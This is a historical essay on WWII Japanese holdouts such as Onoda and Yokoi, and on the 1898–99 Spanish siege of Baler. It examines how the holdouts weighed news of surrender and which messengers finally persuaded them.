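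The order had no legal force by 1974, since the army that issued it no longer existed. Taniguchi was not Onoda's direct superior either. Nagai points out that the army had attached Onoda to the Eighth Division, which put him directly under its commander, Lieutenant General Yokoyama Shizuo. Onoda accepted the order because he recognised Taniguchi's authority. The *Yomiuri Shimbun*, another Tokyo daily, said in a headline that he had been waiting for a justification, meaning an honourable reason to stop. This seems close to the truth for the last year, when he already doubted the war.

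Some Japanese newspapers concluded that the searches had failed because nobody had brought Onoda an order. The *Asahi* wrote that thirty years had been wasted for lack of an order, and the *Mainichi Shimbun* criticised the Health Ministry, which ran the searches, for not understanding a soldier's mind. The newspapers were probably right about 1972 and 1973, when Onoda could hear his brother but would not move without an order. Taniguchi might not have succeeded in the 1950s, when Onoda was much surer of his theory and still had Kozuka to agree with him. Onoda might have waited longer for Taniguchi to whisper his real orders.

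### The case against his account

Onoda gave two press conferences in March 1974, on Lubang and in Tokyo. He said he had learned of Japan's defeat when Taniguchi delivered the order, and that he could never have surrendered without an order. This is hard to reconcile with what he told Urabe, unless he was carefully distinguishing peace from defeat. Most people who heard him would have taken him to mean that he had not known the war was over.

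The historian Beatrice Trefalt doubts this claim. In *Mia's uncle bled to death. She wants to set the record straight*, a report for SBS News (Fulloon, 2022), she points out that Onoda had newspapers and carried a transistor radio. HistoryNet says Onoda admitted that he took the radio in 1965, about seven years after the date Barnett gives, but he still had years of broadcasts from which to learn the truth.

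Trefalt's argument shows that Onoda could have known the war was over, but doesn't prove that he did, because he had a theory that explained the news away, and many people hear accurate news without believing it. She wonders whether the soldiers shared a kind of psychosis, in which a few men together kept up an idea they wanted to believe, and she does not accuse Onoda of simply lying. Her harder question is why men who were uncertain attacked local people instead of just hiding.

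Tsuda Shin, a writer and war veteran, ghostwrote Onoda's memoir and spent three months with him at Ito, in Shizuoka Prefecture, in 1974. Two or three years after the memoir came out, Tsuda published *An Imaginary Hero*, in which he says he repeatedly asked Onoda what he had understood about Japan's defeat. In the excerpt translated into English by Searching For Onoda, Tsuda describes Onoda's answers as "full of contradictions" and says he grew more suspicious the more he heard. He admits that he kept writing and avoided his misgivings when it suited him.

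Tsuda's son, Jun Yamada, goes further, claiming on his blog that Onoda told him he had known the war was over. Yamada says his father also believed Onoda had known. This would settle the matter if it were reliable, but it is one man's report of a private remark, and the filmmaker Mia Stewart, who made it known in English, found the blog only in 2015, after Onoda's death. Tsuda's own testimony is stronger because he did the interviews himself. A liar would be expected to give contradictory answers, but so would a man trying to make thirty years of bad reasoning sound sensible. Tsuda's guilt about the memoir also gave him a motive for attacking it.

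His book also weakens the memoir as evidence. A writer who doubted the story he was telling put into print the scene in which Onoda waits for secret orders. According to HistoryNet, Onoda and a group of publishing professionals shaped the memoir together at a resort. The scene may well be true, but nobody can treat it as a private record of what Onoda thought in March 1974.

Onoda contradicted himself in at least one important way. According to the Taipei Times (2014), he later said that the appeals came from a puppet regime the United States had installed in Tokyo. In his memoir, he says the newspapers proved that Japan had not been defeated. A puppet government in Tokyo would have meant a serious defeat, so the two explanations are consistent only if he imagined that the real Japanese government was carrying on elsewhere.

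Onoda always maintained in public that he had been sincere. In the memoir he says he understood that his world had been a figment of his imagination only when he looked out of a hotel window in Tokyo and saw thousands of cars and no sign of war. He told The Japan Times in the 2007 interview *Hiroo Onoda* that the Second World War ended for him in 1974. The Independent quotes him as saying, "I was ordered to conduct guerrilla warfare and not to die," which explains why he stayed but not what he believed. The catalogue summary for the 2025 reissue of a later memoir, *たった一人の30年戦争*, still says that he fought on without knowing that the war had ended in 1945. Stewart asked him for an interview for five years. Onoda finally agreed, but died in January 2014 before it could take place.

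### The dead of Lubang

In October 1972, the Philippine authorities announced the count of 30 islanders killed and 100 wounded. Onoda says almost nothing about these people in his memoir. Stewart began to investigate after her mother, who comes from the island, read the book and noticed that the shootings were missing. Stewart has spent more than ten years interviewing the victims' families for a documentary, *Searching for Onoda*.

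One of the dead was her great-uncle, Emilio Viaña. He was having lunch with his sons on the family's sweet potato farm on 8 March when a bullet hit him in the thigh. A second hit one of the boys. They hid their father in thorn bushes and rowed him to a fishing port, but he bled to death on the way. SBS News dates the shooting to 1951, while HistoryNet dates it to 1961 and attributes it to Onoda and Kozuka. The ages they give for Viaña imply the same birth date, so one of them probably has the decade wrong.

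HistoryNet describes other killings. In 1964, Ayong Tagle was asleep in a hut during a break from the rice harvest when the two soldiers arrived. The other workers ran, and one who came back found Tagle's headless body in a field, with the crops around it on fire. Francisco Villar died of gunshot and knife wounds in front of his young grandson. A neighbour said the Japanese had shot Bernardo Canals's father. Canals rode out to find him and met men carrying the body home.

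Stewart has at least six death certificates based on police reports, and she says the injuries prove that Onoda was responsible. Death certificates are better evidence of how someone died than of who killed them. But several relatives saw the attackers or were close by, and Onoda did not deny killing people. According to Nagai, Onoda said he killed those who saw him because he had to stay hidden to survive, and he called this self-defence. He and Kozuka also treated farmers who cleared new land as invaders of their territory.

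In October 1972, President Ferdinand Marcos told his officials to hand Onoda over to Japan once they had him safely. An air force officer held meetings in two towns on Lubang to explain this and to calm people who wanted revenge. On 11 March 1974, Marcos received Onoda at the presidential palace, returned the sword Onoda had offered him, and pardoned him for any crimes he had committed during or after the war. According to HistoryNet, there was no investigation before the pardon.

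Many islanders were angry. When Onoda came down from the hills, two Philippine officers flanked him to deter attacks. Vera Files, a Philippine news site, tells of a woman in the crowd, clutching a rock, whose husband had been among those shot. Few people in Japan heard about any of this. Nagai found that the main newspapers did not look into the crimes behind the pardon and hardly ever reported what the victims' families said. In a 13 March survey by another daily, the *Sankei*, 36 per cent of respondents called Onoda's obedience admirable and natural in a soldier, and another 28 per cent said it could not be helped if it was his duty.

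In 1996, Onoda returned to Looc, the town Stewart's family comes from, and gave the local school 10,000 dollars for scholarships. The town council presented him with a resolution asking him to compensate the families of seven people, and about fifty relatives of the dead protested against his visit.

The killings gave Onoda a strong reason to say he had not known the war was over. If he had known, he had murdered farmers and could not describe them as casualties of a guerrilla campaign. He would probably have claimed ignorance whether or not it was true, so his public statements should change an outsider's opinion very little. What he told Urabe deserves more weight because it weakened his own story by conceding that he was nearly certain the war was over before he had any order.

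The killings also gave Onoda a reason to stay hidden whether or not he believed the war was over. Fear had kept Yokoi in hiding on Guam, and Onoda had far more to fear from the people around him. Yet he asked Suzuki for an order, and a man who mainly feared a trial would probably have asked for a pardon or a promise of safety. But an order addressed to a soldier on active duty also helped him, because it supported his claim that he had been one all along.

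Onoda's behaviour before 1973 is somewhat better evidence of his sincerity than his words. He and Kozuka burned rice year after year, and they fired warning shots at the farmers at the start of the raid in which Kozuka was killed. If they had known the war was over and only wanted to survive, they would have had little reason to draw attention to themselves. The evidence isn't decisive, because the fires also kept farmers off land the two men wanted for themselves.

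By the time he spoke to Suzuki, Onoda probably knew, in any ordinary sense, that the fighting was over, and he had suspected it for about a year. This is little evidence of what he believed in 1951, 1961 or 1964, the years to which SBS News and HistoryNet date killings. Stewart believes he knew early on but accepts that she cannot prove it. She also thinks the killings would be just as wrong if he had sincerely believed the war was still on, because the people he shot were unarmed civilians, whom a soldier has no right to kill even in wartime.

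## Which other Japanese soldiers disbelieved, and who persuaded them?

Like Onoda, Captain Sakae Oba wanted an order from a Japanese superior before he would surrender. He and a few dozen men had kept up a guerrilla campaign in the hills of Saipan, in the Mariana Islands, after the Americans took the island in July 1944. After the Americans told him the war was over, Major General Umahachi Amo, a Japanese commander who had survived the fighting, gave him a written order. Oba surrendered with his 46 men on 1 December 1945, three months after Japan's formal surrender and twenty-eight years before Onoda.

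Oba seems to have needed permission to surrender more than he needed information. If he had thought the Americans were forging the news, a Japanese general who arrived with their help would have looked like part of the forgery. But the general's involvement also made the news more believable, so his release order may have both convinced Oba and given him permission. The best-known versions of Oba's story date from decades later, so we can't tell from them which mattered more.

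The evidence of disbelief is better for Peleliu, in the Palau Islands, because the men there acted on it. In late March 1947, Lieutenant Ei Yamaguchi and his 33 men attacked the US Marine detachment on the island, which they are unlikely to have done if they knew the war was over and only wanted to stay alive.

The Americans sent reinforcements and a Japanese admiral, who told the holdouts that Japan had surrendered. They also used letters from the men's families, and a soldier who had left the group returned to talk to the others. Yamaguchi's men surrendered in April. It is hard to separate the effects of three kinds of messenger used within about a month, though short accounts of the episode credit the admiral. He could speak with authority about the surrender, but only the returning soldier could tell the men from experience how the Americans had treated him.

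Akatsu gave Onoda's group the same reassurance in 1950, but only in a note. A man who returns in person can answer questions, and his friends can see whether he is hurt or under guard. He also approaches armed men who may decide he is a traitor, a risk he would be unlikely to take if he were lying.

Oba and Yamaguchi were officers whose men obeyed them, so once a messenger had convinced the officer, the others could follow him out together. On Lubang, obedience helped keep the men in hiding, because their officer, Onoda, was the one who had a theory for why the news was false.

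### Anatahan

In June 1944, a Japanese Navy ship sank near Anatahan, a small island north of Saipan, and thirty survivors reached the shore. They found two Japanese civilians there, Kazuko Higa and her husband's boss at a copra company, along with about 45 islanders. According to Trefalt, the Americans could not convince the Japanese that the war had ended, so they moved the islanders to Saipan. After that, no one on Anatahan except visiting Americans could tell the sailors about the peace. For the next six years, the men hid whenever an American ship approached.

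In March 1950, by Trefalt's account, Higa became the first to leave when she walked out onto the beach and gave herself up while the men were hiding from a landing party. She helped the Japanese authorities identify the others, all of whom they had listed as killed in action. Now that the families knew the men were alive, they asked the government to rescue them, without success. On 26 May 1951 the *Mainichi Shimbun* discussed sending a Japanese ship with letters from home, on the grounds that the men would treat any American vessel as the enemy's.

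About a month later they surrendered to the Americans anyway. The sources give different dates, probably because they mark different steps in the surrender. A petty officer came out around the middle of June. Trefalt dates the group's surrender to 23 June, and by 27 June an American aircraft had spotted 18 men on a beach waving white flags. Hemingway, writing for the Warfare History Network, says the captain of the US Navy tug *Cocopa* and an interpreter landed in a rubber boat on 30 June to accept the formal surrender.

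Popular accounts say that air-dropped letters from their families finally persuaded the men. This is plausible and fits the timing, but Trefalt mentions letters only as the newspaper's proposal. The petty officer also said that the others were well armed, that some had threatened to kill anyone who tried to surrender, and that the leaders claimed to think the war was still on. Even a sailor who believed the Americans would therefore have had good reason to stay where he was. If letters did arrive for the whole group, they might have weakened the threats as well as the disbelief, because each man would have known that the others had heard from home too.

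Letters from home failed to persuade the holdouts on Lubang in 1952. The men on Anatahan had much less evidence against what their own letters said. The war had bypassed their island, and according to Mike Dash History they lived there almost entirely unmolested. No patrols were shooting at them, and nobody had ordered them to hold out until the army returned.

### Seven men and a loudspeaker on Guam

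On Guam, seven men heard the same announcement in August 1945, but their fates differed greatly. The Japanese garrison numbered 20,810 when the Americans invaded in July 1944. By Japan's surrender, the US Marines had counted 18,377 dead and 1,250 prisoners, leaving 1,183 men unaccounted for.

One of those men was Shoichi Yokoi, a tailor drafted into the army. *Private Yokoi's War and Life on Guam, 1944–1972* (Hatashin, 2009) presents an English translation of his autobiography. Yokoi had rejected his publisher's first draft, saying no one could survive for twenty-eight years in the way it described. His wife then wrote down his story more fully. Some of the dates may come from Japan's official military history, because the publisher gave the couple copies of material from it. Yokoi can also hardly have remembered conversations word for word after almost thirty years.

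Yokoi's group had a reason to distrust Japanese voices well before any appeal reached them. In June 1945 Yokoi came across three other Japanese in a hut on a cliff. A few hours after he left, the three heard a rustle, looked out and saw a man who looked Japanese. Then someone shot at them from behind. Yokoi concluded that the man was a prisoner guiding American patrols. The three joined his group, and in mid-July a patrol machine-gunned the group's huts. Three men died, and the others had to leave a fourth behind with a bullet in his abdomen.

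After this the survivors agreed to surrender, a month before their government did. They wanted a go-between they could trust, and one of them, Nihei, hoped to make contact through people he knew in the village of Inarajan, where he had worked. Before they set off they ambushed another patrol and killed four Americans, which is unlikely to have eased their fear of capture. They then got lost, kept running into American bases, and gave up the plan. The teaching that a soldier must never surrender evidently influenced them less that month than is usually supposed.

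Late in July, Yokoi's group picked up a Japanese-language newspaper, printed on Saipan, that accurately reported the Potsdam Declaration and some of its terms. They took the report for propaganda and wondered whether Potsdam was a town on the west coast of Africa.

In August, possibly on the 15th, a man speaking fluent Japanese announced over a loudspeaker that the war had ended. He told soldiers to throw away their weapons, strip to the waist and come to a place the Japanese called Pasture Hill. He said that he was truly Japanese, although he was living on American provisions. The appeals went on for up to two hours. Yokoi and the others ignored them because American guns had shelled the area that morning. But if Yokoi has the date right, the shelling was very weak evidence against the announcement, since shelling that morning would be expected even if the war had ended that day.

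In 1946 a lance corporal called Yamamoto broadcast from a hilltop for about a week. He read out a notice from Sato and Takeda, two staff officers of the 29th Division, promised hot coffee and a ship home, and ended each broadcast with a popular song. Yokoi saw an American flag behind Yamamoto from a treetop and decided that he was a deserter or a prisoner who now worked for the enemy.

The flag should not have counted for much, because the Americans held Guam and their flag would have flown behind any Japanese speaker whether or not the war was over. The song hurt Yamamoto's case. He presumably sang it to show that he was a real Japanese soldier, but Yokoi remembered that the army had strictly forbidden popular songs. Yokoi was already sure that Yamamoto was Japanese but doubted whose side he was on, which no accent or song could settle.

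Yokoi writes that he might have believed Sato and Takeda if they had called in person, and that he deeply regrets that they did not. This is hindsight, but the message from a Japanese general had worked on Saipan a few months earlier, and an admiral's visit would help on Peleliu a year later, so he was probably right about what was missing.

Two of the seven men who heard the August call, Nihei and a soldier named Shimizu, were back in Japan by the autumn of 1946. Bunzo Minagawa stayed in hiding until 1960 and Yokoi until 1972. The other three seem to have died on the island. All seven had heard the same message, so its wording and speaker cannot explain why only some got out. Nihei had already wanted to surrender in July 1945, which may have made a difference. Quarrels had also split the group, including one that began because Minagawa had come out to gather food without a bag. By early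 1946 there were three separate parties in the jungle, so a messenger who won over one of them would have brought out two or three men at most.

### Ito and Minagawa

Minagawa spent most of the following years with Sergeant Masashi Ito. Their last companion died around 1954. They had found leaflets saying that the war was over. Guampedia's *Japanese Stragglers on Guam* reports that they visited a US Army dump every week with homemade knapsacks, and that the stragglers could see the war had gone badly for Japan. They could learn from the dump who held Guam, but not what had happened in Tokyo. Both later said they had suspected the war was over but had no idea that Japan had surrendered or that the Americans had occupied it. They stayed in the jungle because they had learned that Americans killed their prisoners.

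On Saturday 21 May 1960, two villagers from Talofofo seized Minagawa after a struggle, according to *Two Japanese Stragglers Found Here* (1960) in Crossroads, the US Navy's local newspaper. That evening the *Asahi* reported that he seemed convinced the war was still going on. The *Asahi* had very little information at that point, and his conduct over the next few days suggests fear more than a belief that the war continued. He insisted that he had neither seen nor spoken to anyone in sixteen years, to protect Ito. According to Trefalt, it took him days to believe fully that his captors would not kill him.

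Ito was already out looking for his friend Minagawa, who helped the searchers find him on 23 May. Minagawa was an unusual messenger because he was still not quite convinced himself. But Ito was afraid the Americans would kill him, and Minagawa had survived two days in American custody.

When the two spoke to their families by telephone from hospital on Guam, they abruptly asked obscure questions about the past in case the calls were a trick. This was a much better test than Onoda's inspection of leaflets for mistakes, because an impostor could not prepare for questions the men chose themselves. Onoda could not safely have shouted a question back when his brother called to him in the hills of Lubang.

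The right answers did not reassure them, because a real relative might have been forced to speak. Trefalt writes that both men feared for their lives until they left Tachikawa airbase, near Tokyo, and realised that the whole country was not under occupation.

### Yokoi alone

Ito and Minagawa told the Americans that no other Japanese were hiding on Guam, but Yokoi was living in a hole in the ground nearby. The authorities organised a search in 1960, and Ito and Minagawa came back to help with another in 1964. Minagawa had shared a camp with Yokoi in 1945, so he was about as good a messenger as anyone could have found, but the searchers did not find Yokoi.

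Yokoi said he had known about the peace since roughly 1952, so news of it would not have been enough to persuade him by then. Like Ito and Minagawa, he feared the Americans, but according to Mike Dash History he was also afraid that if he went home the Japanese army would treat him as a deserter, court-martial him and probably execute him. He felt shame as well, and the chapter of his autobiography about being found takes its title from the army's rule against living on as a prisoner.

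He also believed that Japan would fight again and retake Guam, and at first he expected this within about ten years. He could therefore have believed the surrender leaflets and still kept waiting.

On 24 January 1972, two local men came across Shoichi Yokoi near the Talofofo River. Trefalt writes that he held out his hands in surrender, while others say he attacked the men because he thought they would kill him. They took him home and gave him hot soup before handing him over to the police.

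There is better evidence for Yokoi's reasons than for those of any other man who hid alone. His admission to the police made him look bad, so he had little reason to invent it, though he could have been wrong about the year because he kept time by the moon. His autobiography is also consistent with a change of mind. He gives reasons for thinking the calls of 1945 and 1946 were false, but by the 1950s he no longer needed such reasons. By then, he needed to hear that nobody in Japan would punish him.

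### Nakamura on Morotai

Teruo Nakamura's beliefs are much harder to determine. He grew up in Taiwan, then a Japanese colony, but spoke little Japanese. After he came out in December 1974, he said he had assumed the war was continuing because aircraft kept flying over. He had noticed them getting faster and sleeker over the years, and attributed this to an arms race. The aircraft came from an Indonesian air base on the island. He was right that they had improved, but this wasn't evidence of war, because air forces also buy better planes in peacetime.

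People in Dehegila, the nearest village, said that a local hunter had befriended Nakamura and sometimes brought him salt and sugar. Hatashin adds that Nakamura could make himself understood on Morotai in his own language. If both reports are right, the hunter could have told him that the war was over. Nobody seems to have recorded what the two men talked about.

Nakamura's fear is easier to establish, and he was partly afraid of his own comrades. He had lived on and off with a larger group of Japanese soldiers, then left for good some time in the 1950s. He hinted angrily that he left because he thought they were plotting to murder him. By leaving, he missed whatever brought nine of them out in 1956, and his former companions assumed he was dead.

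News coverage of Onoda's return led to Nakamura's discovery by reminding people at the air base that pilots had seen signs of a man living in the mountains. They reported this to a Japanese mission collecting the bones of the war dead. Eleven Indonesian soldiers walked for three days to reach his clearing. They came out of the trees singing the Japanese national anthem, which they had memorised, and carrying a photograph of a geisha. Nakamura, who had never been to Japan, was terrified and did not resist. For several days he remained sure that they would execute him.

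He was angry when a journalist asked about his wasted years, and answered that he had been serving his country. He may have thought of himself as a soldier on duty, but he may also have been defending thirty years of his life to a stranger. His answer is therefore weak evidence of whether he knew the war had ended.

### Who could still carry the message

Japanese messengers had the most success in the first two years, when there were still generals and admirals whose word counted with soldiers. Nobody sent one to most of the small groups. Japan's repatriation bureau had brought home more than five million people by the end of 1946, and it did not investigate missing men in earnest until 1950, according to Trefalt. In October 1950 it presumed the last 561 missing navy men dead. Until a member of the group came out and named the others, a holdout was likely to hear only from Americans or their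 prisoners.

Japanese officials later considered that fear might be keeping men in hiding. In February 1959 a parliamentary committee in Tokyo discussed how to win the trust of Onoda and Kozuka. Members suggested that the two might know of the war crimes charges against General Tojo and expect similar treatment. They also wanted the government to ensure that the Philippines did not prosecute the two men, and parliament passed a resolution calling for their safe return. For a man in Yokoi's position, a promise of that kind would have been more useful than news of the surrender.

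Some men came out without a messenger. Police in New Guinea arrested eight soldiers in September 1949 in a village where they had lived since 1944. Minagawa, Yokoi and Nakamura were also captured before anyone had persuaded them. Once captured, the men saw for themselves that their captors fed them and did not kill them. No leaflet could give them that evidence, and a man in hiding could get it only by risking his life.

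Messages were more effective than the famous cases make them look, since men convinced by a leaflet or loudspeaker in 1945 went home and drew little attention. Even a photograph could be enough. Two men who surrendered to police on Guam in May 1948 reportedly did so because of a picture of Hirohito with American military policemen.

The table counts the years from the signing of the surrender on 2 September 1945, and includes Onoda for comparison.

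| Group or man | Time out after the surrender | Messages refused | Who succeeded | What that messenger could offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oba and 46 men, Saipan | 3 months | American statements that the war was over | A Japanese general | A release order from a superior |
| Yamaguchi and 33 men, Peleliu | 1 year 7 months | Earlier news of the surrender, if any reached them | A Japanese admiral, with help from families and a returning comrade | High rank, personal knowledge, and proof that a man could surrender and live |
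| 19 men, Anatahan | 5 years 9 months | Repeated American approaches by sea | Probably their families, by letter | Familiar senders with no military purpose |
| Minagawa, Guam | 14 years 8 months | The 1945 loudspeaker call, leaflets | Nobody; two villagers seized him | Good treatment after capture |
| Ito, Guam | 14 years 8 months | Leaflets | Minagawa, with a search party | A friend who had been in American hands and was alive |
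| Yokoi, Guam | 26 years 4 months | A newspaper and two loudspeaker appeals, all by 1946 | Nobody; two local men caught him | Hot soup, and no punishment |
| Onoda, Lubang | 28 years 6 months | Leaflets, letters, newspapers, radio, his brother's voice | Taniguchi, after Suzuki had made contact | A release order from an officer he knew by sight |
| Nakamura, Morotai | 29 years 3 months | None on record | Nobody; Indonesian soldiers surrounded his hut | Several days in custody without an execution |

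## How did holdouts of earlier wars test the enemy's news?

Ito and Minagawa chose their own test in 1960, questioning their relatives by telephone instead of looking for flaws in what the other side had sent. Lieutenant Saturnino Martín Cerezo had tried something similar in 1899, when he commanded a Spanish garrison in the church at Baler, on the east coast of Luzon in the Philippines. A man claiming to be a Spanish officer came to fetch the garrison, and Martín Cerezo told him to have his ship fire two shots and move to a point that Martín Cerezo named. The ship did both, but Martín Cerezo still decided that it was not a real ship.

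The siege of Baler lasted 337 days, from 1 July 1898 to 2 June 1899. Spain was fighting both the United States and Filipino revolutionaries under Emilio Aguinaldo in the Philippines. Manila surrendered to the Americans on 13 August 1898, and Spain gave up the islands in the Treaty of Paris on 10 December. The Spanish garrison in Baler kept defending a church for nearly six months after the treaty. During that time, the revolutionaries besieging it began a new war against the Americans.

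Martín Cerezo told the story in a memoir, *El sitio de Baler*. F. L. Dodds, a US Army major, translated it in 1909 as *Under the Red and Gold*, and Spain's defence ministry has reissued that translation as *The siege of Baler* (Martín Cerezo, 2019). A second witness, the Franciscan friar Félix Minaya, spent most of the siege inside the church and left a manuscript. Pedro Ortiz Armengol, who compares the two accounts in Revista de Historia Militar (1990), finds that they agree on almost everything, but that Martín Cerezo leaves some things out. He credits one soldier with a daring raid to burn the enemy's forward positions, while Minaya says a second man, José Alcaide, went too. Alcaide later deserted and became Martín Cerezo's bitter enemy, so the lieutenant was apparently willing to leave out facts when it suited him.

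### Half-true news

In July 1898 the besiegers at Baler told the garrison in the church that Filipino forces had surrounded Manila and would soon take it. Nobody in the church believed them. The news was only half true, because the Americans were the main force besieging Manila. The besiegers at Baler may not have known this, since the town was remote, about a week from Manila by light carriage.

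On 20 August the besiegers sent in two captured friars, Minaya and Juan López, to describe Spain's defeats. Captain Enrique de las Morenas, then in command, asked what news they had, and then whether they had seen the defeats themselves. They had reached Baler the day before and knew only what other people had told them. Lieutenant Juan Alonso said it was all a lie, and las Morenas invited the friars to stay, as Minaya had hoped.

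Las Morenas had asked the right question, since prisoners who repeat their captors' news add almost no evidence for it. But Alonso treated the prisoners' answer as if it showed that the news was false, when it showed only that they were poor witnesses.

A better witness, Pedro Aragón, came from Manila on 25 September. He was a local man whom the Spaniards had jailed on suspicion after an earlier rising, and he had got out of prison there when the city surrendered. His freedom was hard to explain if Spain still held Manila. But he had good reason to dislike the garrison, and his visit failed as well.

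Disease killed Alonso in October and las Morenas in November. Martín Cerezo, now the only officer, had 39 soldiers, a doctor and the two friars with him. He left further appeals unanswered so that the besiegers would not learn that his superiors were dead. This was a sensible military precaution, but it also kept him from questioning the other side.

The besiegers tried newspapers next. Cariño writes in *The Unbelievable Story Of The Siege Of Baler (Part 2)* that the Filipino commander left copies of *La Independencia* and *La República Filipina* in January 1899. Minaya wrote that a visiting Spanish captain had brought them, and the memoir records only that they appeared one night. The newspapers confused the few men who read them. Some articles celebrated Filipino victories over Spain, which seemed inconsistent with a surrender to the Americans. Others reported a peace signed in Paris, under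 which the United States would pay Spain 20 million dollars. Because the winner of a war does not usually pay the loser, the readers could not work out who had won.

All of this was true, but Martín Cerezo tore up the papers and refused to read any more. He could have taken their strangeness as slight evidence that they were genuine, because a forger trying to persuade him that Spain had lost would probably have invented something simpler.

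His distrust of *La Independencia* had some basis, because the newspaper was misleading about the treatment of prisoners, the subject that mattered most to men thinking about surrender. Moreno Jerez (1900), in *Los prisioneros españoles en poder de los tagalos*, describes the newspaper as the organ of the revolutionary government. Its first issue claimed that some nine thousand Spanish prisoners had fairly comfortable lodging, food and medical care, but Moreno Jerez concluded that their treatment had not been humane, at least in the first months.

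### Two Spanish captains

Between 30 May and late September 1898, Spanish garrisons all over the Philippines surrendered to the revolutionaries. Moreno Jerez estimates that this left about 8,200 Spanish military men as prisoners of the Filipinos. The besiegers could therefore find a real Spanish officer to deliver almost any message, and the holdouts could not tell from his accent or education whether he was speaking freely.

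On Christmas Day 1898 the besiegers announced the arrival of Captain Belloto, a prisoner of war whom a Filipino general had sent with a friar. Belloto was supposed to tell the garrison that the Americans held Manila and Aguinaldo held the north of Luzon. The men met him with mocking noise, and Martín Cerezo took him for an impostor. Belloto later said that he had gone without conviction, and they may have noticed. The garrison was right to suspect that the enemy had sent him, even though his news was true.

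The next captain, Miguel Olmedo y Calvo, did come from Spanish headquarters. On 14 February 1899 he approached under a truce with a message from the Spanish commander in Manila. It announced the treaty with the United States and ordered the detachment to leave the church and bring its guns, ammunition and valuables to Manila. But Olmedo wore civilian clothes and showed no badge, and Martín Cerezo doubted him.

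Cariño reports that Martín Cerezo relied on Article 748 of the Spanish military regulations, which dealt with checking that an order was genuine. He had no way to communicate with Manila, so he could not check. A rule written for an army with working communications thus allowed him to refuse any order for as long as the siege lasted.

The clothes were weaker evidence than he supposed. Real envoys normally wear uniform, so the lack of one was a little suspicious, but anyone holding thousands of Spanish prisoners could also have obtained Spanish uniforms. The address on the message didn't help either. Las Morenas had been dead for almost three months, but the garrison had hidden his death, so both a real message and a forged one would have been addressed to him.

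### Guns in the distance

The men in the church also had physical evidence of how the war was going. On 30 March 1899 the besiegers opened fire with a newly arrived modern cannon, and Martín Cerezo recognised it as a Spanish gun from Cavite, the naval base near Manila. The gun showed that Spain had suffered a serious defeat close to Manila, and the besiegers had hauled it over the mountains to attack the church, not to inform him about the war. Cariño asks why he did not conclude that Manila had fallen, which goes a little too far, because Spain could have lost Cavite and kept the capital.

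On the afternoon of 11 April the garrison heard ten cannon shots from the *Yorktown*, an American gunboat in the bay that had been sent to collect the Spaniards. The men in the church assumed it was a Spanish ship coming to rescue them. They fired three volleys in reply, lit fires on top of the tower and stayed awake all night. The next day the besiegers fired on the American landing party and captured the survivors, and the *Yorktown* left. The garrison decided the ship had gone back to Manila for reinforcements.

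They had assumed the ship was Spanish because of distant gunfire and a searchlight, and they kept believing this even though the rifle shots they heard from the shore sounded like Remingtons, not the Mausers that Spanish forces used. They had just turned away a Spanish captain carrying written orders, so they evidently required much less proof for news they wanted to hear.

### Two shots and a move to Los Confites

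At the end of May a sentry heard a ship's whistle. The garrison first suspected another trick by the besiegers. That afternoon Lieutenant Colonel Cristóbal Aguilar y Castañeda came to the church with the visible signs of office that Olmedo had lacked. A soldier in Spanish uniform accompanied him, carrying a Spanish flag. Aguilar had a commission from General Diego de los Ríos to bring the detachment to Manila aboard the steamer *Uranus*, and safe-conducts from the Americans and from Aguinaldo.

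Nobody in the church recognized Aguilar, and Martín Cerezo now supposed that General de los Ríos had changed sides and taken officers like Aguilar with him. *Los últimos de Filipinas* (Marrero Cabrera, 1999) quotes a page of Martín Cerezo's memoir in which he asked whether it was reasonable to let the insurgents in to cut his men's throats. He argued that they had attacked him and were still attacking, while he was only defending himself. If there was peace, he wrote, they should set the example and withdraw first.

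This was a fair demand, because a withdrawal, unlike a letter, would have required the besiegers to give something up. But the treaty was between Spain and the United States and did not oblige the Filipinos to lift a siege. The garrison was also still killing them. In late March the Spaniards had ambushed and killed two, and shortly before Aguilar arrived they had poured boiling water over a party sheltering behind the church wall and shot seventeen as they ran. The Filipinos could be expected to keep attacking whether or not Spain had made peace.

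Martín Cerezo then asked, as a test, that the ship fire two shots and take up a position at a place called Los Confites. Aguilar hesitated but agreed, and the next day the *Uranus* fired twice and moved there.

A demonstration agreed in advance has the same advantage as Ito and Minagawa's questions, and it also requires the doubter to state what would count as success before he knows the result. The revolutionaries had almost no navy, so the demonstration was hard to fake. Martín Cerezo nonetheless announced that the ship was a mock-up made of bamboo and palm thatch, and that strong swimmers were moving it across the water.

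The holdout's claim that the ship was bamboo is an auxiliary hypothesis, a side assumption that lets someone keep his main belief when the evidence goes against it. Such assumptions can be reasonable, but he adopted this one only after the ship had passed the test. If a moving, firing ship could be bamboo, there was no point in asking to see one.

The test also could not resolve Martín Cerezo's suspicion, because a general who had gone over to the enemy could have brought a real steamer with him. The *Uranus* would have passed whether Aguilar was loyal or a traitor. At best the manoeuvre could show that Aguilar controlled a ship, and the two men never agreed on what would follow if he did.

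At three in the afternoon Aguilar came back and asked whether they were convinced. Martín Cerezo now objected that the ship had no room for the garrison's guns, stores and papers, which was inconsistent with his belief that it was a bamboo model. Aguilar replied that they could leave everything behind. Martín Cerezo took this to mean that the real purpose was to get the guns for the besiegers. The order of February had told him to bring them, which may have added to his suspicion.

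He also told Aguilar that he had food for three months. He admits in his memoir that the rice had run out the day before and only a few tins of sardines remained. Aguilar asked sarcastically whether he would surrender if General de los Ríos came in person. When Aguilar departed, he left a bundle of Spanish newspapers. Some of the soldiers thought Aguilar had told the truth and wondered at their lieutenant's stubbornness, but the ship sailed before they could act.

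Another explanation for the refusal, rumoured in Manila, was that Lieutenant Martín Cerezo had murdered Captain las Morenas and was afraid of punishment. Minaya's manuscript is good evidence against this. Minaya, a friar who did not much like Martín Cerezo, followed las Morenas's last illness closely and described how he talked in delirium to his wife and children, who were in Spain.

### The notice about Málaga

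The newspapers included copies of *El Imparcial*, a Madrid daily, with reports of the naval defeat in Manila Bay and the loss of Cuba and the Philippines. Martín Cerezo and the doctor, Rogelio Vigil, read them repeatedly. According to Marrero Cabrera, whose account is partly dramatised, they marvelled at how well the Filipinos had copied the typeface, page size and paper. The revolutionaries did have printing presses, including one they had confiscated from the Augustinian friars to print *La Independencia*. The close match made it more likely that the newspapers were real, but Martín Cerezo took it only as a sign of the forgers' skill, much as Onoda later did with his radio.

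With the food gone, he planned to break out at night and march through the jungle to Manila. He had two prisoners, Corporal Vicente González Toca and Private Antonio Menache, who had plotted in February to desert with Alcaide and had been in chains since. On 1 June he had them shot without trial, so that they would not burden the march. That night the besiegers were guarding their trenches too heavily for anyone to get through, so he put the escape off for a day.

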